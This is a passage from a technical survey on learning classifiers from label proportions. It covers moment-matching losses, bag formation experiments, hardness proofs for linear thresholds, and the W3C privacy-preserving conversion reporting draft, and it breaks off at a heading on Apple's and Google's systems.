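If the model class contains the true posterior η, adding orders can only shrink the set of models that minimize the expected loss. Given a bag's features, the average of the target at each order equals the moments that η implies, because the labels are independent. The loss at that order is lowest only for models with exactly those moments. Since η minimizes the loss at every order at once, a model minimizes the total loss only if its moments match those of η at every order up to s. Every model that minimizes the loss for s = 3 therefore also minimizes it for s = 2.

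The set can stay the same when s rises, and it never shrinks to a single model if the bags always contain the same instances. If the class does not contain η, fitting moments of one order may conflict with fitting those of another, and the argument fails. At s = k, the moments determine the full distribution of the counts, so if the class contains η, matching them selects the same models as maximizing the likelihood.

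The computation stays manageable because the order of the classes in a moment does not matter. With 10 classes and s = 8, there are 43,758 distinct entries per bag. With 100 classes, there are 176,851 at s = 3 and would be 4.6 million at s = 4, so Ma and colleagues stopped at s = 3.

In their tests, LLP-MM had the highest average accuracy in all nine combinations of dataset and bag type, including 84.2% on CIFAR-10 with random bags. They also tested it on 13 types of blood cell, grouping most cells by patient. Macro-F1, which gives rare and common cell types equal weight, was 29% for proportion matching. For LLP-MM, it was 52% with s = 3, 66% with s = 5 and 70% with s = 8.

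These scores are probably too high for all methods, because the researchers reported each run's best test score during training. Better evidence that the moment loss itself helps comes from a method that also trains the network to recognize artificial images. Replacing only that method's proportion-matching loss with the moment loss raised accuracy in all 12 comparisons on CIFAR-10, by up to 13 points.

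The study did not include L²P-AHIL or LLP-DC. For random bags of 128 on CIFAR-10, LLP-MM reached 66.7% accuracy. The LLP-DC paper reports 94.5%, but with a different network, twice as many epochs and heavily distorted copies of the images. The training recipe may therefore matter more than the choice of bag loss. Neither paper tests LLP-DC's pseudo-labels together with the moment loss.

### When the unbiased loss goes below zero

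The losses with the strongest guarantees did worst in these tests. EasyLLP computes a stand-in label, ỹ = kα − (k − 1)p, then weights the loss for a positive label, ℓ⁺, by ỹ and the loss for a negative label, ℓ⁻, by 1 − ỹ. The stand-in label is usually outside the range from 0 to 1, which makes one of these weights negative.

In the earlier example with k = 10 and p = 0.3, ỹ is −2.7 in a bag without positives, so each member's loss is 3.7ℓ⁻ − 2.7ℓ⁺. If the network gives a member a 0.001 probability of being positive, the cross-entropy losses are ℓ⁻ = 0.001 and ℓ⁺ = 6.9, and the member's loss is about −18.6. This loss falls without limit as the probability approaches 0. In a bag with four or more positives, ỹ is above 1, and the network can lower the loss without limit by pushing every member's probability towards 1. Both weights are nonnegative only in bags with exactly three positives, which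 make up 27% of random bags.

A flexible network that memorizes the training images can therefore keep reducing its loss by giving every member of a bag the same extreme prediction, depending on whether the bag's proportion is high or low. The same failure appeared with positive and unlabeled data. The theory of Busa-Fekete and colleagues does not rule it out, because they assume a loss with an upper limit B, and cross-entropy has none. Even with a bounded loss, their proof allows the estimate to change with α at a rate of up to 2kB for bags of size k, so larger bags allow the estimate to fall further below zero.

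In the moment-matching study, EasyLLP averaged 29.4% accuracy on random bags of CIFAR-10 images, and the centered estimator of Applebaum and colleagues averaged 34.9%. Taking the absolute value of the loss raised these to 45.9% and 47.3%, still far below the accuracy of proportion matching. On bags of similar images, both methods without this change predicted a single class for every image. The researchers blame negative losses, but such bags also violate the random-bag assumption that makes the estimates unbiased, so the cause is less clear there. The centered estimator does not always collapse like this, since it usually had the lowest loss for large bags in its developers' own tests.

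The debiased square loss avoids the problem. If both of its terms come from the same bags, it cannot be negative, because the bags' average squared error is at least the square of their average error. In the same tests on random CIFAR-10 bags, it reached 81.7%, two percentage points more than proportion matching.

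## How bag size and bag formation affect accuracy

The accuracy of a classifier trained on proportions depends on the bag size k, the rule that assigns instances to bags, and how much the proportions vary between bags. In random bags these three change together, because larger bags have more similar proportions. The sample-size bounds in k assume random bags, so they cannot separate the three effects. Experiments can separate them by changing the grouping rule while keeping k fixed.

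### Three grouping rules and four bag sizes

In their study of moment matching, Ma and colleagues ran eleven methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet (another collection of photographs in 100 classes), with bags of 16, 32, 64 and 128 images. They filled the bags in three ways:

- **Random bags.** They shuffled the images and cut the list into bags.
- **Clustered bags.** They sorted similar images into clusters and drew a new mix of clusters for each bag. The mixes are uneven, so two images in a bag come from the same cluster at least half the time.
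- **Proportion-first bags.** They drew the class proportions of each bag at random, centered on equal shares, and then picked images to match.

The table gives the accuracy in percent of LLP-MM, the moment-matching method, which had the highest average over the four sizes in every row.

| Dataset | Bags | k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 93.97 | 91.99 | 84.13 | 66.74 |
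| CIFAR-10 | Clustered | 94.04 | 92.33 | 89.12 | 75.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | Proportion-first | 93.54 | 88.25 | 76.83 | 70.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random | 72.06 | 67.14 | 57.79 | 23.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | Clustered | 72.24 | 67.89 | 58.84 | 45.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | Proportion-first | 72.01 | 67.36 | 58.02 | 7.18 |
| miniImageNet | Random | 65.94 | 59.79 | 44.76 | 8.49 |
| miniImageNet | Clustered | 66.99 | 59.65 | 45.91 | 28.36 |
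| miniImageNet | Proportion-first | 66.37 | 59.96 | 44.91 | 3.43 |

At bag size k = 16, the grouping rule changes accuracy by at most about one percentage point, but at k = 128 on CIFAR-100, accuracy ranges from 7% to 46% depending on the rule. Accuracy falls as k grows partly because there are fewer bags. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 make 3,125 bags of 16 but only 390 bags of 128.

Each figure is the average of the best test accuracies from three runs, so all the figures are optimistic. This bias is unlikely to explain gaps of 20 to 40 points between grouping rules, because it affects every cell of the table in the same way.

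### The spread of the proportions

The proportion-first bags make it possible to study the third variable separately. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of their class shares is about 3.0 percentage points at every bag size k (apart from rounding to whole images), while in random bags it shrinks as k grows.

| Bag size | Spread, random | Spread, proportion-first | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, proportion-first |
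|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 94.0 | 93.5 |
| 32 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| 64 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 84.1 | 76.8 |
| 128 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 66.7 | 70.7 |

At every bag size, the bags with more varied label proportions gave higher accuracy. The order of the bags reverses at k = 128, both in how varied their proportions are and in accuracy. This pattern holds for ten of the eleven methods, all but EasyLLP.

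On CIFAR-100, the class shares in proportion-first bags vary by only 0.3 points around 1%. If the image counts follow those shares as closely as whole numbers allow, a bag of 128 has one or two images of nearly every class. On average, a random bag of the same size has no images of 28% of the classes and at least two images of 37%. So the proportion-first bags are almost interchangeable, which probably explains the 7%.

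In the extreme case, all bags have the same proportion. If every bag of 100 has exactly 30 positives, a model that predicts 0.3 for everybody matches every bag's proportion. The true posterior does worse on the same loss unless the features determine the labels, because its average prediction varies from bag to bag. More bags do not help, and the learner has to rely on the features, as proportion-SVM did with the voting records.

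### No method is best for every kind of bag

LLP-MM had the best averages, but other methods often did better with large bags. The table shows accuracy in percent at k = 128.

| Method | CIFAR-10 random | CIFAR-10 clustered | CIFAR-10 proportion-first | CIFAR-100 random | CIFAR-100 clustered | CIFAR-100 proportion-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLP-MM | 66.7 | 75.2 | 70.7 | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.2 |
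| Debiased square loss | 61.9 | 64.7 | 68.8 | 25.7 | 35.6 | 13.6 |
| Proportional value classification | 64.4 | 64.1 | 66.8 | 12.1 | 29.8 | 4.4 |
| Proportion matching | 60.0 | 72.9 | 61.4 | 17.7 | 46.1 | 5.2 |
| Bag identity as a noisy label | 60.0 | 72.7 | 64.6 | 17.4 | 46.2 | 4.8 |
| FlowLLP | 40.1 | 69.6 | 55.4 | 12.0 | 42.6 | 2.8 |
| ROT | 35.0 | 60.0 | 38.2 | 5.3 | 29.4 | 2.8 |
| Centered estimator, absolute value | 33.1 | 20.3 | 37.9 | 7.2 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
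| EasyLLP, absolute value | 33.8 | 19.7 | 39.6 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Centered estimator | 27.2 | 10.8 | 28.9 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| EasyLLP | 26.4 | 10.8 | 24.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

On CIFAR-100, the debiased square loss was the most accurate method with random and proportion-first bags, while two simpler methods narrowly beat LLP-MM with clustered bags. The pattern was the same on miniImageNet. Clustering raised the accuracy of plain proportion matching on CIFAR-100 from 18% to 46%, but lowered accuracy for all four versions of the estimators that need random bags to be unbiased.

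The ranking of methods can change again when bags come from a real source. In their blood cell test, Ma and colleagues put each patient's cells in one bag, which gave 219 bags, and split 3,204 cells without a patient number into 26 more. The bags held 1 to 207 cells, with an average of 105. ROT, which was near the bottom of the CIFAR-100 columns, had the highest accuracy here, 94.1%, just ahead of LLP-MM with 93.9%. But most cells belong to a few common types, and on macro-F1, which counts rare types equally, LLP-MM scored 70% and ROT 56%. Proportion matching fell to 77% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 13 points between runs. These scores are also optimistic, because the researchers used macro-F1 on the test set to choose which version of each model to report. They also warn that unmeasured patient traits may link the labels of cells from the same patient, which would violate their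 assumption that labels are independent given the features.

### Why similar members help

Suppose that all 100 members of a bag have the same features and that each is independently positive with probability 0.8. The bag's proportion then estimates that probability with a standard error of 0.04. The 100 individual labels would give no better an estimate, because it does not matter which of the identical members are positive. A bag of 100 formed at random, by contrast, can provide as little information as one label.

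The drawback is that such a bag contains no information about differences between its members. If a publisher groups people by age, and every age group has the same mix of men and women, the proportions show how the posterior changes with age but not whether it differs between the sexes. A second set of bags, grouped by sex, would provide this information.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Aggregated Data*, turned this idea into an exact method. They call bags whose members share the values of chosen features *curated bags*. Their model is additive: its score f(x) is a sum of sub-models, each of which uses only some of the features and can be a neural network. The loss must have the form

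b(f) − y·f + c(y),

which covers the square loss, the cross-entropy loss and the Poisson loss for counts. For cross-entropy, the derivative of one instance's loss with respect to a weight w in sub-model s is (h(x) − y)·∂s/∂w. In a bag whose members agree on every feature that s uses, ∂s/∂w is the same for all of them, so the average derivative over the bag is

(h̄ − α)·∂s/∂w.

The average derivative over a bag depends on the labels only through the proportion of positives. If four people with the same phone have predicted probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and three of them are positive, the average derivative for that phone's weight is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, whichever three they are. Training on proportions therefore takes the same steps as training on labels, provided that every sub-model has a set of bags within which all its features are constant. In the simplest case, with one weight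 per feature value, the proportions and bag sizes give the number of positives for each value, which is all the mean operator contains.

The method is "lossless" only compared with the same additive model trained on individual labels. Suppose young iPhone users and old Android users click on an ad, nobody else does, and the four groups are equally large. The click rate is 50% for each age group and each phone, so bags by age and bags by phone don't help predict who clicks. Grouping by both age and phone would show exactly who clicks, but grouping by more features makes bags smaller and protects privacy less.

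Chen and colleagues compared two ways of forming bags on 41 million advertising records from Criteo. Feature-based bags grouped records that had the same values for a pair of features, while random bags ignored the features. With feature-based bags, training on aggregate labels gave the same test loss as training on individual labels. Random bags always did worse, and their error grew with bag size. The comparison favors feature-based bags, because each record contributed to one proportion for every chosen pair of features but to only one random bag at a time.

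### Choosing the feature to group by

Advertising platforms often choose the grouping features, and the choice affects how hard the learning problem is. *LLP-Bench* (Brahmbhatt, Pokala and colleagues, 2023) studies this effect with 70 datasets built from two Criteo collections. In 62 of them, each bag holds the rows that share the same values in one or two columns. The other eight have random bags of 64 to 512 rows.

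The larger dataset has about 45 million ad impressions and 26 categorical columns. Grouping rows by one column or a pair of columns gives 351 possible ways to form bags, but the researchers kept only 52. One column splits the data into just three bags, which is too few to learn from. Two pairs each produce more than 8 million bags with fewer than six rows on average, and bags that small give little privacy.

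Brahmbhatt and colleagues propose four measures of difficulty:

- the standard deviation of the label proportions, since a model that predicts the average for everybody looks nearly optimal when this is small;
- the average distance between instances in different bags, divided by the average distance within a bag;
- the average bag size;
- the distribution of bag sizes, since a few very large bags can hold many of the instances and provide very little label information.

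The first two agree with the image experiments, where varied proportions and similar members both helped. None of the four is sufficient alone. For example, three very large bags can differ widely in their proportions but still provide only three numbers to learn from.

### Instance-level and bag-level losses

The best loss also depends on how the bags were filled. Proportion matching with a square loss is a *bag-level loss*: it compares α with the bag's average prediction h̄. An *instance-level loss* compares α with each member's prediction, as if everyone in the bag had the label α. Javanmard, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Aggregate responses*, show how the two are related. For a single bag,

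(1/k)·Σᵢ(α − h(xᵢ))² = (α − h̄)² + (1/k)·Σᵢ(h(xᵢ) − h̄)².

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the bag, so the instance-level loss penalizes different predictions for members of the same bag. For the four phone users, the bag-level loss is 0.0625 and the penalty is 0.075, so the instance-level loss is 0.1375.

This penalty is very harmful in random bags. The expected α of a bag that contains x is p + (η(x) − p)/k, so a model trained on the instance-level loss learns this value instead of η(x). With k = 10 and p = 0.3, the model predicts 0.35 for an instance with a posterior of 0.8 and labels it negative. When all members of a bag are identical, α is an unbiased estimate of η(x), so the penalty is harmless.

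The penalty also reduces noise, and Javanmard and colleagues calculated the balance for linear regression with random bags. Let ψ be the number of instances per feature and σ² the variance of the noise, and scale the problem so that always predicting zero has an error of 1. With many features, the errors approach the following values:

| Loss | Error from bias | Error from noise |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-level | 0 | σ²·k/(ψ − k) |
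| Instance-level | (1 − 1/k)·(1 − (ψ − 2)/(k(ψ − 1))) | σ²/(k(ψ − 1)) |

With k = 10 and ψ = 50, the bag-level error is 0.25 and the instance-level error is 0.81 when σ² = 1. When σ² = 10, they are 2.5 and 0.83. The instance-level loss has the lower error only if the noise variance is more than about 3.3 times the signal variance, and even then it is barely better than predicting zero. Multiplying the penalty by a factor between 0 and 1, which can be chosen by cross-validation, can give a lower error than either loss.

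### Grouping by expected response

If the learner can choose the bags, the instance-level loss becomes much more attractive. Javanmard, Fahrbach and Mirrokni (2024), in *PriorBoost*, bound its error for linear and logistic regression by a noise term plus a multiple of

Σⱼ Σᵢ (η(xᵢ) − η̄ⱼ)²,

where η̄ⱼ is the average posterior in bag j and the inner sum covers its members. To minimize this, members need similar posteriors but not similar features. A young iPhone user and an old Android user can share a bag if both have a 30% chance of clicking.

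The resulting problem is one-dimensional k-means clustering with a minimum bag size. The best solution is to sort the instances by their posterior η and cut the list into consecutive groups. For posteriors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 and bags of two, sorting gives a within-bag sum of squared deviations of 0.01, while pairing 0.1 with 0.9 and 0.2 with 0.8 gives 0.5. *Aggregating Data for Optimal and Private Learning* (2024) derives the same clustering problem for bags of equal size.

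Sorting by η requires knowing η, which is the goal of training. PriorBoost gets around this in rounds:

1. Split the data into T parts, put the first part in random bags, and train a model on their average labels.
2. Use the model to predict the response of every instance in the next part.
3. Sort that part by prediction, cut it into bags, and request only the average label of each bag.
4. Train a new model on these bags alone, and return to step 2.

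The first model is badly biased, but the sorting depends only on the order of the posteriors, and p + (η(x) − p)/k increases with η(x). A model that approximates this expression well enough therefore puts the instances in roughly the right order.

In simulated linear regression with eight features and about a million instances split into 256 parts, PriorBoost matched the test error of training on individual labels for every bag size up to 64. With random bags, the error rose as the bags grew. A variant that kept the data from all earlier rounds learned more slowly and ended with a higher error, because the first, poorly sorted bags stayed in its training set. Logistic regression gave similar results. In both cases the model could represent how the expected response depended on the features, so its predictions could become nearly perfect. With a poor model the bags would stay mixed, and the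 researchers prove an error bound that grows with the square of the mismatch between the actual bags and the ideal ones.

Javanmard and colleagues also prove that the error with sorted bags vanishes as the data grow, while the error with random bags and the instance-level loss stays above about (1 − 1/k)² of the signal because that loss is biased. The bag-level loss does not have this bias, but sorted bags still do better than random bags trained with it. Their noise term is of the same order as with individual labels, while the bag-level loss on random bags has a noise term about k times as large.

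Larger bags can even improve accuracy when the publisher adds random noise for privacy. *Label differential privacy* limits how much a change in one person's label can affect the published result. Changing one label in a bag of size k shifts the bag's average by at most an amount proportional to 1/k, so larger bags need less noise. With this protection, PriorBoost became more accurate as k grew, while random bags became less accurate. At a fixed level of privacy, the best bag size for PriorBoost increased with the number of instances.

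### Kinds of dependence and model selection

*Evaluating LLP Methods* (2023) sorts LLP problems into four variants, called naive, simple, intermediate and hard, by how features, labels and bags depend on one another. EasyLLP, the mean map and moment matching each rely on a different form of independence, so a method that suits one variant can fail on another.

The grouping rule can also affect how an analyst should choose between methods. Without individual labels, analysts usually compare methods by their error on held-out bags. In Tsai and Lin's tests, the reliability of this check varied widely with the dataset and the type of bag unless they rounded the predictions first.

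## Computational hardness of learning from proportions

A learner can have enough data to determine a good classifier and still be unable to compute it. The sample-size bound for exact matching assumes that the learner picks the classifier that matches the most bags, but gives no method for finding it. Trying every candidate works only with few features. With two features, straight lines can divide 1,000 instances into positives and negatives in at most 999,002 ways, few enough for a computer to check. With 100 features, hyperplanes can divide them in up to about 10¹⁴⁰ ways.

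*Learnability of Linear Thresholds from Label Proportions* (Saket, 2021) studies this problem in its simplest form. A classifier *satisfies* a bag if it labels exactly the right number of members positive. Some unknown linear classifier satisfies every bag the learner gets, and the learner has to find a linear classifier that satisfies as many of them as possible. If every bag has one member, this is ordinary classification with noiseless labels, and linear programming quickly finds a classifier that satisfies them all, but the problem becomes difficult once bags have two members.

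### Why bags of two are harder

Let w·x be the score of instance x, with a constant feature included in x, so that a positive score means a positive label. A labeled positive a requires w·a > 0, and a labeled negative requires the opposite. These constraints are linear in the unknown weights w, and so are the constraints from pure bags. For a bag {a, b} with one positive, the scores must have opposite signs:

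(w·a)(w·b) < 0.

This constraint is quadratic, and the weights that satisfy it do not form a convex set. If a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), then (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are both valid weights, but their average (0, 0) is not. Linear programming cannot handle this constraint directly because it requires averages of valid solutions to be valid. The learner could instead solve a separate linear program for each way of choosing the positive member of every mixed bag, but 50 mixed bags give 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵.

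Simple fallbacks for labeled data also fail with bags. With labeled data, either a classifier or its reverse labels at least half of the instances correctly. But if a classifier gives both members of a mixed bag the same label, its reverse also gives them matching labels, so neither satisfies the bag.

### Relaxing the constraints

Saket's algorithm replaces the weights with a matrix C whose entries are the products wᵢwⱼ. The product (w·a)(w·b) equals aᵀCb, which is linear in C. The matrices that come from a single w are still not a convex set, so the algorithm also allows sums of such matrices. These are the *positive semidefinite* matrices, and optimizing over them under linear constraints is a *semidefinite program*, which computers can solve efficiently. The algorithm then has to turn C back into one classifier:

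1. Solve for a C with aᵀCb ≤ 0 in every mixed bag, aᵀCb ≥ 0 in every pure bag of two, and xᵀCx > 0 for every instance.
2. Factor C as LᵀL and replace each instance x by the vector Lx. Members of a mixed bag are now at least 90° apart, and members of a pure bag at most 90°.
3. Draw a random direction g and label x positive if g·Lx > 0. This is a linear classifier with weights Lᵀg.
4. Keep this classifier or its reverse, whichever satisfies more bags.

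The boundary in step 3 separates two vectors with probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180°. It therefore satisfies a mixed bag at least half the time. It also keeps the members of a pure bag together at least half the time, and step 4 gives at least half of those bags the right label, so on average at least a quarter of all pure bags are labeled correctly.

In the example with a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the program may return the matrix for w = (1, −1). The two vectors then point in opposite directions, so every random boundary separates them. It may also return the identity matrix, which puts them 90° apart and makes the classifier completely random. The guarantee must also hold in this second case.

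If a share s of the bags is pure, the algorithm satisfies at least s/4 + (1 − s)/2 of all bags on average, while linear programming on the pure bags alone satisfies at least s. For any s, at least one of these bounds is 2/5 or higher. This guarantee is weak, since flipping a coin for each instance also satisfies half of the mixed pairs and a quarter of the pure pairs on average, but the algorithm also produces a rule for labeling new instances.

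The algorithm often does much better than its guarantee. On 100 bags, each a random pair of points with 10 features, it satisfied 85 on average, compared with 64 for the best of 100 random linear classifiers. With 100 features the two were almost equal, at 52 and 51. Saket also built bags that random classifiers rarely satisfy, by putting nearly identical points in mixed bags and nearly opposite points in pure ones. With 100 features and 100 such bags, the algorithm satisfied 93 and random classifiers satisfied 4.

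### Bags of three

In a mixed bag of three, the proportion no longer determines which pairs of scores have opposite signs. In *Algorithms and Hardness for Learning Linear Thresholds from Label Proportions* (2022), Saket uses the weaker fact that the first member's score must differ in sign from at least one of the other two. He adds a switch for each pair, equal to 1 if the signs differ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying an unknown switch by the unknown C would again make the problem quadratic, so he replaces each product with a new positive semidefinite matrix that cannot exceed C.

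In every mixed bag, at least one pair of the solution's vectors is then at least 30° apart. A random boundary separates that pair with probability at least 30/180 = 1/6, which leaves the bag with one or two predicted positives. Either the classifier or its reverse then has the right number, but not both, so the guarantee halves to 1/12.

| Bag | Guaranteed chance of satisfying it |
|---|---|
| Pure, one or two members | 1/4 |
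| Mixed, two members | 1/2 |
| Pure, three members | 1/8 |
| Mixed, three members | 1/12 |

In tests with 100 bags of three and 10 features, again with mixed bags of nearby points, the algorithm satisfied 97% of the bags and labeled 98.6% of new instances correctly, compared with 4% and 53% for random classifiers. On scattered points with 40 features, it did no better than random, satisfying 40% of bags and labeling 53% of instances correctly. For bags of four or more, Saket could guarantee only a weaker goal, which counts a mixed bag as a success if it gets at least one positive and one negative label. He left exact satisfaction for these sizes open.

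### Limits on any efficient algorithm

A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient algorithm for it would also solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. Saket proved in 2021 that, for bags of two with one positive each, it is NP-hard to find a linear classifier that satisfies more than half of the bags by any fixed margin, even when some linear classifier satisfies all of them. His algorithm satisfies half of these bags, which matches this limit.

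The 2022 paper extends the hardness to larger bags. For any constant k, it is NP-hard to satisfy more than 1/k of the bags when each has up to k members, and for k = 2 the fraction is 4/9. Both results also apply to any rule that combines a fixed number of linear classifiers.

The proofs start from *Label Cover*, a problem in which every node of a network needs a label and each connection restricts which labels can go together. It is NP-hard to tell whether some labeling meets every restriction or every labeling violates nearly all of them. Saket gives each combination of a node and a label its own features and builds bags from them, so that a labeling that meets every restriction becomes a linear classifier that satisfies every bag. If a classifier has large weights on a few features, one could read off a good labeling from them. Otherwise, it behaves on these bags like a random classifier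 that labels each member positive independently with some probability c.

The exact limits come from the largest fraction of bags that such a coin can satisfy in expectation. Suppose that a third of the bags are positive pairs and two thirds are mixed pairs. The coin satisfies a positive pair with probability c² and a mixed pair with probability 2c(1 − c). The best choice is c = 2/3, which makes both probabilities 4/9. For general k, the bags contain 1, 2, …, k positives equally often. The coin's probabilities of producing these counts add up to at most 1, so it satisfies at most 1/k of the bags in expectation.

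Unless P = NP, the best possible guarantee is therefore between 40% and 44% for bags of up to two examples, and between 8% and 33% for bags of up to three.

### Boolean functions

An OR of yes-or-no features is easy to learn from noiseless labels. The learner starts with all features and drops every feature that occurs in a negative instance. *Hardness of Learning Boolean Functions from Label Proportions* (Guruswami and Saket, 2024) proved that this problem and similar ones are NP-hard when the learner sees only label proportions. In each row of the table, a rule of the first kind satisfies every bag.

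| Rule that fits all bags | Rule the learner must produce | Bag size | NP-hard to satisfy more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | AND of a fixed number of ORs | Up to 2 | Any fixed share, however small |
| OR | OR of ANDs of limited length | Up to 2 | 1/2 |
| Parity | Parity | Up to k | k/2ᵏ⁻¹ |

The first row includes the case where the learner must output a single OR. Satisfying even 1% of the bags with an OR is NP-hard, but Saket's algorithm satisfies 40% of the same bags with a linear classifier. Every OR is also a linear classifier, so searching the larger class is easier.

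A parity function labels an example positive if an odd number of chosen features are present. Parities are easy to learn from bags of two, because a mixed bag only requires its two labels to have an odd sum, and linear algebra modulo 2 can solve such equations. In a bag of ten, an odd total may be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, so the equation gives much less information than the proportion. The limit for bags of ten is 2%, and an algorithm in the same paper achieves 0.4%.

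### One large bag

*On the Complexity of Learning from Label Proportions* (2020), in which Fish and Reyzin correct and extend their 2017 paper, studies an earlier model with only one bag. The learner gets a sample of unlabeled instances and the share of positives among them. It must find a rule from a given class that predicts a share of positives in the whole population close to the true share, but the rule does not have to label any individual correctly.

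Although this goal is weaker, it is not easier for every class. Fish and Reyzin prove that if a class has finite VC dimension and is efficiently learnable in their model, it is also efficiently learnable from labels. The proof encodes all the labels in one total. For example, given five labeled instances, three of them positive, it creates a population in which each positive has weight 5 and each negative has weight 1. The positives then have 15 of the 17 units of weight. No other selection of instances adds up to 15, so a rule that matches the total must label all five correctly.

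The converse fails, since ORs and ANDs without negated features are easy to learn from labels but have no efficient learning algorithm in this model unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. The argument for ORs treats each instance as an element and each feature as the set of elements that have it. An OR of some features labels the union of their sets positive, so matching the proportion means choosing sets whose union has a given size.

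Learning from proportions can encode the known hard problem of covering a collection of elements with non-overlapping sets of three. Suppose there are six elements, each set is given seven private elements that no other set contains, and the goal is a union of size 20. One set gives 10 elements, and three or more give at least 24, so the union must consist of two sets. Two sets have 14 private elements, so they reach 20 only if together they cover all six original elements. Parities are also hard to learn in this model if, as conjectured, learning parities from noisy labels is hard.

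If the instances are uniformly random binary strings, it is easy to find a linear classifier that matches the total number of positives. The learner picks a random direction, sorts the sample along it, and sets the cutoff so that the right number of instances is positive. The direction of the resulting classifier is unrelated to the labels.

### Gaussian features

The worst-case results allow any arrangement of instances and bags, but learning can be efficient under a specific distribution. *PAC Learning Linear Thresholds from Label Proportions* (Brahmbhatt, Saket and Raghuveer, 2023) shows this for Gaussian features. It assumes that a linear classifier determines every label and that each bag has kα random positives and k(1 − α) random negatives, with the same k and α in all bags. The goal is to label individuals correctly.

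The algorithm relies on two ways of drawing a pair from a bag. If we draw the second member after putting the first one back, the two have different labels with probability 2α(1 − α). If we keep the first one out, the probability is higher by a factor of k/(k − 1). With one positive in a bag of four, the two probabilities are 37.5% and 50%. Instances with different labels are on opposite sides of the boundary, so the second way produces larger differences across the boundary, but not along it. The algorithm uses this as follows:

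1. Take one random member from each of many bags and compute the covariance matrix Σ_B of their features.
2. Take two different members from each of many other bags, subtract one from the other, and compute the covariance matrix Σ_D of the differences.
3. Find the direction r that maximizes the ratio rᵀΣ_D r / rᵀΣ_B r, which is a standard eigenvector calculation.
4. Choose between r and −r, which have the same ratio, by checking which one satisfies more bags.
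5. If the boundary may not pass through the origin, choose the cutoff that satisfies the most bags.

If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the ratio is exactly 2 in every direction parallel to the boundary. When the boundary passes through the center of the Gaussian, the ratio perpendicular to the boundary is 2.38 for bags of four with one positive, but only 2.01 for bags of 100 with 25 positives. Because 2.01 is so close to 2, large bags need much more precise covariance estimates. The number of bags proven sufficient grows with the number of features, with 1/ε⁴, where ε is the allowed share of wrong labels, and with the eighth power of k, although Brahmbhatt and colleagues consider the powers of k an artifact of their analysis. Step 4 fails if α = 1/2, because a classifier and its reverse then satisfy the same bags.

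A simpler method works for any other α if the Gaussian is centered at the origin with the same variance in all directions and the boundary passes through the origin. Averaging one random member from each bag gives a vector that points towards the more common class, at right angles to the boundary. This requires only about 1/ε² bags, ignoring the dependence on the number of features.

### What hardness implies for neural networks

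Similar hardness results are still appearing for related problems. *Learning Partition Trees for Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) proves that, given pairs of points, it is NP-hard to find a reasonably balanced linear cut that separates few pairs, even if a perfectly balanced cut separates none. But worst-case hardness does not show that typical datasets are hard. Saket notes that ordinary linear classification is also NP-hard when an adversary can corrupt a small share of the labels. People still train linear classifiers on noisy data with good results.

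The bags in the proofs also differ from those in most experiments. The proofs use bags that encode Label Cover problems, whereas image benchmarks, according to Brahmbhatt and colleagues in LLP-Bench, fill their bags by random sampling. An algorithm can use the structure of random bags without matching any bag's label proportion exactly. For example, using kα − (k − 1)p as a stand-in label turns learning from random bags into ordinary training with noisier targets.

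The theorems also restrict the answer to a fixed number of combined linear classifiers, while practitioners can enlarge a network as the data grow. Finding a simple rule that satisfies the training bags is hard, but a sufficiently large network can easily satisfy them by memorizing an arbitrary choice of kα positives in each bag, provided the bags do not overlap and no two instances are identical. This memorization does not help with new instances.

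Unless P = NP, no efficient method for training linear classifiers can come close to satisfying every satisfiable collection of bags. Any proof that an efficient method works must therefore assume something about the data, such as Gaussian features or random bags.

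## Conversion reports in privacy-preserving advertising

When a web page has space for an ad, advertisers bid for it in an automatic auction. To choose a bid, an advertiser needs η(x), the probability that showing the ad to this visitor will lead to a purchase, given features x such as the page and the type of ad. Advertisers have usually estimated η(x) from individual records. A tracking cookie identifies the same browser on the site that showed the ad and the site that made the sale, so each *impression* (one showing of an ad) has its own label. Browser makers have proposed systems that instead report *conversions*, the purchases or sign-ups that follow an ad, as noisy totals for groups of impressions, or bags, even though the advertiser must still bid on each impression separately.

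### From one purchase to a noisy total

The main current proposal is a draft standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which standardizes web technology. Its editors work for Google, Mozilla and Meta. With the example settings in W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), a purchase goes through the following steps:

1. A news site shows an ad and asks the browser to store the impression for seven days under group number 3. This number is the grouping key, and it might stand for one version of the ad.
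2. Five days later, the same person buys something from the advertiser. The shop's site asks the browser for a report with 20 groups. It gives this purchase a value of 3 and sets the highest value for any purchase at 7.
3. The browser searches its stored impressions from the past 14 days. It finds one, so it puts 3 in group 3 and 0 in the other 19 groups.
4. The browser checks the shop's privacy budget for the week of the impression. The draft assumes noise with a scale of 2 × 7/ε, which is 14 for the privacy parameter ε = 1. A search over several weeks then costs 2 × 3/14 = 0.43 for a purchase of value 3. If the remaining budget is too small, the report contains only zeros.
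5. The browser encrypts the report in two parts for two independent servers and gives it to the shop, which cannot read it. The shop gets a report even if the browser found no ad or the user has turned the feature off.
6. The shop sends a batch of at least 20 reports to the servers. They add up the reports without seeing any single one, add random noise and return 20 totals. The reports stay secret as long as one of the two servers is honest.

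Suppose 10,000 impressions had group number 3 and 150 of them led to a purchase of value 3. The true total is 450, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 20, so the shop might receive 437. In the notation of the earlier sections, this is a bag with k = 10,000 and α = 1.5%, and the noise in α has a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points. A group with only ten purchases would have a true total of 30 and the same noise, so its proportion would be almost useless.

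### Apple's and Google's systems

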